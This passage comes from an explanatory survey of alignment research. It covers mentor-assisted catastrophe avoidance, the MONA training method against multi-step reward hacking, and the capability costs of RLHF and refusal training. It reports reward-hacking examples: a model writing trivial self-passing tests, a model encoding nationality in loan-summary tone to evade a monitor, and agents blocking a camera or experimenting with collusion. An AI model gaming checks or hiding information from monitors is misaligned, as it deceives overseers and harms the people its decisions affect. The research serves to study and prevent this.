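Mentee's guarantees hold only in the limit, so they do not show how much help an agent needs before it can manage alone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) quantifies this. In its model, each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up as they did for the robot with the red button. The agent never sees the probabilities, because in real life people see only whether a disaster happened. It can learn only by asking the mentor what to do.

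Asking is useful only if the answer applies to more than one situation. Plaut and his co-authors therefore assume "local generalisation", which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation s, π^m is the mentor's policy, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between two situations. In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues use the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the mentor treated the smaller one adds at most 0.002 to the risk. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, the two spots are not really similar, and a good description of the situation should place them far apart. The agent does not need to know L, but it needs to measure how far its current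 situation is from those it has asked about.

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help goes to zero, then in some cases the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the possible situations, numbered from 0 to 1, into many small sections. The right action in each section is chosen independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly risky in the middle.

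Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks about only a handful of them during a million steps. It has to guess in the rest, and half of its guesses are wrong, so it takes about 500,000 wrong actions. With an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per wrong action, its chance of surviving is roughly e^(−12.5), or four in a million.

This mentor is hard to learn from because its policy has no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a much better result when the policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. This means that a learner who guesses each answer and then hears the right one makes mistakes less and less often. For example, the rule "operate if the spot is bigger than some cutoff" is learnable because every answer narrows down the cutoff. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. Both measure how many situations the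 class can answer in every possible combination. The cutoff rule has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff leads to operating on the smaller of two spots but not the larger. The result for finite VC dimension also requires that the situations the agent meets are not too concentrated in one small region.

Under either condition, an agent that plans for a long enough run can make both its rate of asking and the total risk of catastrophe it adds to the mentor's arbitrarily small. The agent acts on its best guess about the mentor's policy and asks when a situation is unfamiliar. The longer the run, the stricter its standard for what counts as familiar must be. In this model, an agent that can ask for help can therefore learn any policy in the presence of catastrophic risk that it could learn without that risk.

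### From avoiding disaster to earning reward

An agent that only has to avoid disaster could do nothing, if doing nothing is safe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no way back from some of them. The paper defines regret as the difference between what the mentor and the agent would each earn if they started from the same place and acted separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every step. Mentee's guarantee is more lenient, because it compares Mentee only with what the mentor would earn from wherever Mentee has ended up.

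Their proof builds the agent in stages:

1. Start with a standard learner that hears the mentor's answer at every step. Let it hear the answer at only k randomly chosen steps out of T. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most T/k times what the standard learner would make in k steps.
2. Add a rule for unfamiliar situations. Before acting, the agent looks for the nearest situation in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. If that situation is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks and does what the mentor says. By local generalisation, each remaining mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.
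3. Leave the agent as it is, and treat leaving the mentor's course as the catastrophe. The agent never sees the payoffs, so the limit on its risk holds for every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including this one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being off course costs at most 1 a step. The regret is therefore at most about T times the added risk.

The best balance between asking and risk depends on n, the number of dimensions it takes to describe a situation. Plaut and colleagues choose

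$$k = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}, \qquad \varepsilon = T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \text{regret} \lesssim T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

if constants and logarithms are left out. With one dimension and a million steps, the agent hears about 32,000 answers at random and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.001, for a total of 0.032, and multiplying by a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000. With ten dimensions the same calculation gives about 534,000.

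| Dimensions | Distance at which the agent asks | Regret after a million steps | Steps until regret averages 1% of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.1 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The number of questions grows at the same rate as the regret, so with ten dimensions the agent would ask on more than half of its first million steps. The full theorem also multiplies the regret by L and by a term that grows with the logarithm of T. For a million steps that logarithm is about 14, which would push the ten-dimensional figure past a million. That is more than the agent could lose, so the theorem guarantees nothing for ten dimensions on that timescale. A real agent could do far better than these worst-case upper limits, but it may also face far more than ten dimensions, since a camera image has thousands.

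Plaut and colleagues call their limits "only barely sublinear" when n is large, because the agent has to ask about every region of the space at least once and the number of regions multiplies with each dimension. They suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples could help a great deal. Their agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has built.

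*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask but can choose to do nothing, which always earns 0. The agent can also act on a policy it already has, for a reward of at most 1 but with no limit on the loss. It knows that this policy works in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually with distance from that situation. An agent that always acts on the first step, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret. If situations are drawn from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent can bring its average regret down to zero by acting only near familiar situations and stopping where the evidence shows harm. If every situation is very far from the familiar one, no algorithm can do this, because any test might be ruinous. The agent can then stay safe only by never acting, which means it learns nothing.

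### Doing better than the mentor

An agent that only copies its mentor's judgement repeats its mentor's mistakes. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better to avoid a dangerous use of AI altogether if no nearly perfect mentor exists for it. Their agents also never observe rewards, so they cannot tell when a different action would earn a higher reward than the mentor's.

Kosoy's earlier agent does observe rewards, and it can beat its mentor, which Kosoy calls an advisor. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy and requires much less of the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have at least a small chance ε of taking the best action. Suppose a machine has three safe levers that pay 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a fourth that wrecks the machine. An advisor who picks among the safe levers at random averages 0.5. Once the advisor pulls the 0.8 lever,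 showing that it is safe, the agent can pull that lever every time.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and after a while picks again. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent lets the advisor act instead. It drops hypotheses when they become too unlikely.

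An agent with discount factor γ, which counts each step's reward γ times as much as the previous step's, plans over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proved that its regret, as a share of the maximum reward, is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and that the number of times it defers grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring the constants, an agent planning over 100 million steps would lose at most 1% of the reward and defer about 100 times. But the constant for regret includes the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so with only ten hypotheses, the agent would need to plan over about ten billion steps before the bound on its regret fell to 10%. The proof also requires a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in such an environment could eventually ask about every state, whereas a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

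*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the finite list and allows several mentors. Its agent considers every environment that a computer could simulate. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that much worse ones are possible, down to a large negative number such as −1,000. Once it is getting high rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With a worst case of −1,000, a roughly 1 in 500 chance of permanent disaster is enough for a mentor to step in.

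Mentors also take over at random so the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only a little faster than T^(2/3). The share of time the agent spends under supervision falls toward zero, but slowly on their schedule. With a discount factor of 0.99, after a million steps there is a 1% chance at each step of starting a handover that lasts about 230 steps. Mentors would therefore still be in control about 70% of the time. After a trillion steps, the share would be about 4%.

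When acting for itself, the agent is guaranteed never to be the first to cause any event that a short enough computer program could recognise, and only a mentor can be. Each extra bit in the program's length doubles the imaginary loss needed for protection, so guarding against events that are harder to describe makes the agent more cautious about everything. The agent might also build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The agent cannot be run exactly, because nobody can compute its beliefs.

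The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. The agent can combine familiar actions more effectively than its mentors do, but it will never cure a disease if the cure requires an achievement that is beyond all of them and that a short program could recognise. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, if someone can first prove them safe.

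## Agents trained without reward for later consequences

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes a training method from Google DeepMind. The agent gets credit for each step's immediate reward and for how promising the step looks to an overseer, but not for any reward the step leads to later. The method relies on the fact that an overseer only has to recognise a good step when the agent takes one, while a mentor has to know how to do the task. Unlike LCDT, which builds myopia into the agent's decision rule, MONA changes only how developers train the agent.

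MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A chatbot that flatters people to get good ratings does this in a single step. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that work only in combination, such as blocking a camera and then doing something the camera would have prevented. Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect, partly because the early steps can interfere with how people judge the later ones. MONA does not address single-step hacks, which Farquhar and his co-authors consider easier to catch and usually less dangerous.

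### Two ways to assign credit

In each situation s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest total reward from then on:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, \pi(s_j))\Big] \Big)$$

Here r is the reward for one step, T is the last step and γ is the discount on later rewards. MONA replaces the whole sum with one number from the overseer:

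$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \big)$$

The immediate reward is r^I. The approval, r^A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without checking what the action leads to.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program earns the share of those tests that it passes. The model can write three kinds of test, with made-up scores:

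| Tests | Overseer's score | Share of tests passed | Total reward | How often the program really works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Very easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 10% |
| Excellent but unfamiliar | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 100% |

With no discount, ordinary training reinforces writing very easy tests, because they lead to a total reward of 1.8. MONA compares only the overseer's scores at the first step, so it reinforces writing thorough tests. The model still earns reward for passing tests at the second step, so it learns to write better programs, but that reward never teaches it to write easier tests. This works even if the overseer doesn't know that easy tests make cheating possible, as long as it scores them slightly lower than thorough ones.

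Farquhar and colleagues showed what each kind of agent has an incentive to control, using the rule about paths of arrows that Everitt and colleagues had proved. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA limits this to the step's immediate result, its reward and the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA may therefore still gain by making a bad step look good.

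### Three tasks with a way to cheat

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested the programming example on a real model. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on 649 programming problems. The model wrote ten tests for each problem, and a fixed copy of Gemini scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered enough cases. The model then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests, with a small penalty for long code. Both training methods used the same rewards. The researchers told the model to be a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to show any improvement.

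After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was cheating heavily. Given a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, models trained the ordinary way scored higher on their own tests, but models trained with MONA scored higher on a separate set of good tests.

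In a podcast interview (Filan, 2025), Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why MONA prevented the easy tests, since easy tests can be correct and an overseer that scored only correctness should rate them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner said the copy of Gemini acting as overseer probably gave thorough tests higher scores without being asked to, much as a person might find ten identical tests odd. The team did not try an overseer that scored only correctness. With such an overseer, MONA would neither encourage nor discourage easy tests.

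In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the most an agent could earn without using nationality was

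$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The MONA model earned a reward of about 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored almost perfectly, while its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned that very little income was left over. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's reward fell sharply and the MONA model's did not change. MONA's alignment tax is nearly 0.6 in reward, but about zero in terms of what the designers wanted, because 0.4 is the best that a fair agent could do.

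The third experiment used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and the game ended when the camera detected a box going in. But an agent could push a box in front of the camera and then push both boxes into the hole. To calculate approval, the researchers first trained an expert that never cheated, then scored each move by how well the expert would do afterwards. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval because the expert would not exploit it.

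*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures from data that the original team released. Neural networks trained the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7%. With MONA, they cheated 0.0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9%. MONA also did more than keep agents from discovering the trick. An agent that already cheated in every game unlearned the trick in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task.

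Farquhar and colleagues also tried a series of auctions in which two agents could collude to keep prices low. With ordinary training, the agents experimented with collusion, for example by opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal that they would pay more than usual. But they settled on honest bidding, as agents trained with MONA did, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

### Looking further ahead

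The coding and loan tasks have only two steps, so the planning horizon is one step under MONA and two under ordinary training. On the grid, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from one step to 50, the length of a full game. With perfect approval, a one-step agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, agents began to cheat, first from starting positions where cheating took the fewest moves. When the grid was changed so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, agents could plan further ahead without cheating.

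They also added random errors to the approval. Agents then needed to look further ahead to do the task, but there was usually still a range of horizons at which they did it without cheating. Lindner put this range at roughly 5 to 15 steps. Worse approval raises the lower end of the range, because the agent has to make up for the overseer's mistakes, while the number of steps needed to cheat stays about the same. Lindner was surprised by how little the errors mattered, but called random errors "pretty benign" and thought a systematic bias could do more harm.

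A longer horizon does not always increase reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that looks all three steps ahead takes the first path again. Because such cases exist, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a shorter horizon rules out any particular class of reward hacks. A move that sets up a hack might earn approval for an unrelated reason, and the agent would then be only a few steps from completing the hack.

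### What the overseer cannot foresee

In the programming example, a model trained with MONA also never learns to write the excellent but unfamiliar tests, because the overseer scores them at 0.7, below the thorough ones. Its programs therefore work 60% of the time instead of 100%. The restriction discourages harmful plans, but also brilliant ones that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn a move like "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant.

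The overseer now supplies the foresight instead of the agent, and two theorems in *MONA* show how much the results depend on the overseer. If the overseer's approval of an action equals the reward that the best possible policy would collect afterward, MONA finds a policy that collects as much reward as any other. If approval equals the reward that some expert would collect afterward, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because at every step the agent can choose the best action given that the expert would take over from there. That action may be better than the one the expert would have chosen.

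A better overseer can therefore close the gap, but one that is better only at predicting reward can bring the cheating back. If the overseer in the programming example approved of easy tests because it foresaw that they would lead to a perfect score, it would recreate ordinary training. Filan argued that the dangerous overseer is one of intermediate ability, who can tell that a plan will succeed but not that it will succeed by bad means. For example, an overseer might correctly predict that a new company structure will make money without noticing the fraud that makes it profitable. Lindner agreed that this could happen, but thought it unlikely that someone would predict the result so well and misjudge how it would come about. Farquhar and colleagues warn that prediction markets could cause the same problem. Traders might notice that a loan summary hides the applicant's nationality and bet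 on a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why.

A related failure occurred in the loan task. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as approval, instead of asking an overseer for an opinion. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The agent was still myopic, but its approval now depended on the results of its summaries.

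It is unclear how much a good overseer would miss. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was a good example, because Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some opening moves by AlphaGo's successors made sense to people only after they looked about ten moves ahead, in games of around 200 moves. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected such an agent to become significantly superhuman, because people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had. Lindner also thought MONA could outperform cautious agents that avoid novelty or defer to people, though nobody had compared them.

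In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah suggest that an agent could explain its novel plan to the overseer. A commenter proposed having two AI systems debate each step in front of a human judge, who would mark down any step they couldn't follow. Another commenter asked why the overseer shouldn't choose the actions itself. The researchers replied that in the loan task, the agent improved with training even though it and the overseer started as the same model. Part of that improvement came from feedback on whether the agent's final decisions were right.

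### Learning during a task

MONA restricts what training rewards, and it leaves a finished agent free to learn while it works. The agent can use everything it has seen so far, and it can experiment on purpose if training has taught it to. In the ten-round game with an untried option, an overseer who plans well would expect 6.3 from the last nine rounds if the agent tries the option now, and 6.0 if it waits a round. Adding the immediate rewards gives

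$$0.4 + 6.3 = 6.7 \qquad\qquad 0.5 + 6.0 = 6.5$$

MONA therefore reinforces trying the option immediately. But if the overseer forgets that the agent can learn, and expects 4.5 from the last nine rounds either way, the total is 4.9 for trying the option and 5.0 for not trying it, so the agent learns not to experiment.

The same freedom limits the safety guarantee. Training with MONA gives an agent no reason to set up a later hack, but the agent might still do so if it picked up long-term goals some other way. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this a reasonable concern.

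### Later tests and objections

Heath also replaced the perfect approval on the grid with a learned overseer, built from two simple models that predicted whether a move belonged to intended play or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that fails this often has few chances to cheat. The result shows how much performance MONA can lose when approval is poor and training is short. Longer training might have improved the agent or brought the cheating back.

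Lindner expected collecting good approval feedback for MONA to be expensive, perhaps costing more than MONA saves in computing. In some experiments, though, agents trained with MONA found good first steps sooner and so needed less data. Developers also have to decide how long a step is. Lindner suggested the longest step in which the model could not do irreversible harm, such as an hour's work on a research project that takes a day.

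Byrnes (2025), in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, accepts that MONA would remove the motive for sneaky power-seeking, but rules MONA out "for capabilities reasons". One reply pointed out that ordinary training also rewards actions over a limited period, which is currently too short for such schemes to earn reward. Another commenter expected that period to lengthen as AI companies make progress.

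In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked so well. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, answered that MONA often lowers measured reward and that serious reward hacking was still rare. The paper advises against using it on early 2025 systems and recommends better monitoring instead. Other training methods for long tasks can do what MONA forbids. *ABSeeker* (2026), for example, rewards a search agent for individual steps but works out those rewards backwards from the final answer.

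The original team wanted to test MONA on more realistic tasks, but found it too hard at the time to train language models over many steps, even with ordinary methods. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) has since tested 13 leading models on tasks that involve using a series of tools, where the models can cheat by skipping checks or tampering with the functions that grade them. Some tasks are chained together to stand in for the longer horizons that MONA was designed for.

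## Language models trained to be helpful and harmless

Chatbot developers mostly use simpler safety training than MONA. They show a model examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people prefer. This training makes harmful answers less likely, sometimes much less, but it doesn't forbid any plan or guarantee safety. Researchers can test a real model before and after the training, so much of the measured evidence on alignment taxes comes from it.

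### How the training works and what it can erase

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue a text, which is not the same as answering a question. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what a list did in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. They turned GPT-3 into a more useful model, InstructGPT, in three steps:

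1. People wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers adjusted the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used about 33,000 such requests to train a separate reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that people prefer.
3. The language model answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

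The last two steps are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the final step, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model as it was before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the penalty for moving them. Without a penalty, the model may drift into odd text that happens to score well.

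Both methods adjust parameters that the model's other abilities also depend on. A change that makes refusals more likely may also make the model worse at French, and the new training data contains nothing that would restore that ability. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

Models can also forget old abilities when they are trained on tasks unrelated to safety. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. With supervised fine-tuning, the model lost more of its old abilities as it got better at the new task, while reinforcement learning made it just as good at the new task with almost no loss.

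Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference in forgetting to how far each method moves the model from its original output probabilities. Suppose a model has to name an even digit, and it currently says 2 with probability 60%, 4 with probability 30% and 3 with probability 10%. Reinforcement learning rewards any even digit, so it only has to move the 10% that is on 3. If the examples for supervised fine-tuning all say 4, the model has to move 70% of its probability to get the same perfect score. KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities moved on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a similar experiment with handwritten digits, and 71% in the language-model experiments. When they fine-tuned the digit network on labels chosen to move it as little as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So the choice of examples may matter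 more than the choice of method.

### The first measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) began with an alignment method that needs no training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they put a prompt of about 4,600 words before each request, made up of 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Small models got worse at tasks such as writing code, presumably because the long prompt interfered with the task. Large models, with up to 52 billion parameters, did about as well as they did without the prompt.

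The alignment tax was clearer in InstructGPT. These scores are for the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and the prompts included either a few solved examples or none.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
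| DROP, with examples | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

For the last column, Ouyang and colleagues paired each RLHF update with another update that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. This restored most of the lost performance without making people like the answers less, but it doubled the training time. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not work as well. On their smallest model, the scores didn't recover even when they raised β, which sets the strength of that penalty, to a hundred times its usual value.

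The repair looks nearly complete when the prompt includes examples but much worse when it doesn't, especially on DROP. This suggests that the model could still do the task but no longer answered in the form the test required. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses a more general version of this idea, the "shallow alignment hypothesis" that some safety training changes how a model responds more than what it knows. The evidence fits the hypothesis in some models but does not establish it for all.

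InstructGPT was trained mainly to be helpful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also rewarded harmlessness, using conversations in which people tried to provoke bad behaviour. Their small models showed a severe alignment tax. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on standard tests when the prompt contained no examples, and did as well as before when it did. Models already specialised in code became better at programming, probably because they followed instructions better. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses" and warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

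Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for a cheaper repair. They took the model's parameters from before RLHF, θ₀, and from after it, θ, and averaged them:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

With α = 0.4, a parameter that RLHF had moved from 2.0 to 3.0 would go back to 2.4. On a model with three billion parameters, this averaging gave a better balance between reward and retained ability than nearly all the other methods Lin and colleagues tried, including stopping early and penalising movement. It even beat replaying pretraining text on two benchmarks out of three. They then improved the balance by using different proportions for different layers. But averaging also undoes some of what RLHF achieved, so it reduces the trade-off between alignment and ability without removing it.

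### What refusals cost a reasoning model

Newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some have lost much of their reasoning ability in safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe response. Responses in the DirectRefusal dataset had one short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while those from the SafeChain dataset had long reasoning. They then counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions got a harmful answer.

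| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, the reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more likely to give harmful answers. Training with DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight processors, so almost all of the alignment tax was lost performance.

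It is less clear how much of this loss is due to safety. The DirectRefusal examples taught the model to refuse, but they also taught it to think briefly, which is a disadvantage in a mathematics contest. Huang and colleagues did not report a useful control, which would be training on 1,000 harmless questions with equally brief thoughts. They also used supervised fine-tuning on text that the model had not written, and this kind of training caused the most forgetting in *RL's Razor*. Some of the tests are also small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the ten-point drop after SafeChain is a difference of three answers.

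Results on two other reasoning models varied widely. On GPQA, a DeepSeek model lost 1.01 points, or about two questions, after training on SafeChain, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway. That explanation would fit the digit experiment. A model called LIMO lost 8.08 points after the same training, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

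SafeChain's creators had reported that their data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of theirs. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to shrink the tax, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter safety reasoning gives a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. That is hard to reconcile with the damage from DirectRefusal's short thoughts, unless their content matters as well as their length. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that earlier repairs still left a slight loss.

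### Removing the harmful part of an update

A more precise repair is to find the part of each safety update that would damage general ability and leave it out. Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat safety training as a case of continual learning, in which a system has to learn new tasks one after another without losing the old ones. They take a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers and calculate the direction in which a change to the parameters would make the model worse at them fastest. If u is that direction, with length 1, and g is the gradient of the safety loss, they replace g with

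$$\tilde{g} = g - (g \cdot u)\,u$$

A loss is a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and training moves the parameters a small distance against its gradient. Take a model with only two parameters, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, −2), and let each step be 0.1 times the gradient. The ordinary step changes the parameters by (−0.1, 0.2). To a first approximation, this lowers the safety loss by 0.5 but raises the general loss by

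$$(-0.1)(0.6) + (0.2)(0.8) = 0.1$$

The projection removes the conflict. Since g · u = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, the new gradient is (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), and the step becomes (−0.16, 0.12). The general loss now changes by −0.096 + 0.096 = 0, so the model gives up none of its general ability. The safety loss still falls by 0.4, which is four fifths of the drop without the projection.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues protect two directions in a real model, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They recalculate both every few steps because the directions change as the model changes. Their hardest test uses two rounds of safety training, first supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

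| Test | Qwen before | Ordinary training | With projection | Llama before | Ordinary training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (refusing harmful requests) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |

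On Qwen, the projection almost eliminated a 12-point tax on instruction following, and the model got slightly better at refusing harmful requests. On Llama, it recovered more than half of a 24-point loss. Older methods did worse in the same experiment. Averaging the weights brought Qwen's IFEval score back to 60.44, and mixing in general data brought it to 56.93, but each method lost more than two fifths of the improvement on StrongReject.

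The projection protects only what its examples represent. Qwen's MMLU score fell further with the projection than without it. When the researchers protected only helpfulness during preference training, the SimpleQA score dropped to 1.94, but when they protected only truthfulness, it stayed at 3.17. The method also trades some of the performance loss for longer training, with one round of supervised fine-tuning going from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

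The individual test scores are better evidence than the summary figure, which makes the improvement look more general than it is. The average gain across ten tests of safety and ability rises from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen. This average uses each test's percentage change, so about 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where the model went from answering 1 question in 190 correctly to 1 in 33.

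The projection can also discard useful progress. Suppose the safety gradient in the two-parameter model is (2, 1). The ordinary step lowers the safety loss by 0.5 and the general loss by 0.2, so general performance needs no protection. The projection still removes the part of the step that lowers both losses. The remaining step lowers the safety loss by only 0.1 and leaves the general loss unchanged. Sun, Liu and colleagues avoid this in SAVeR² by projecting only when the two goals conflict. They also train on mathematics, code and general questions alongside safety.

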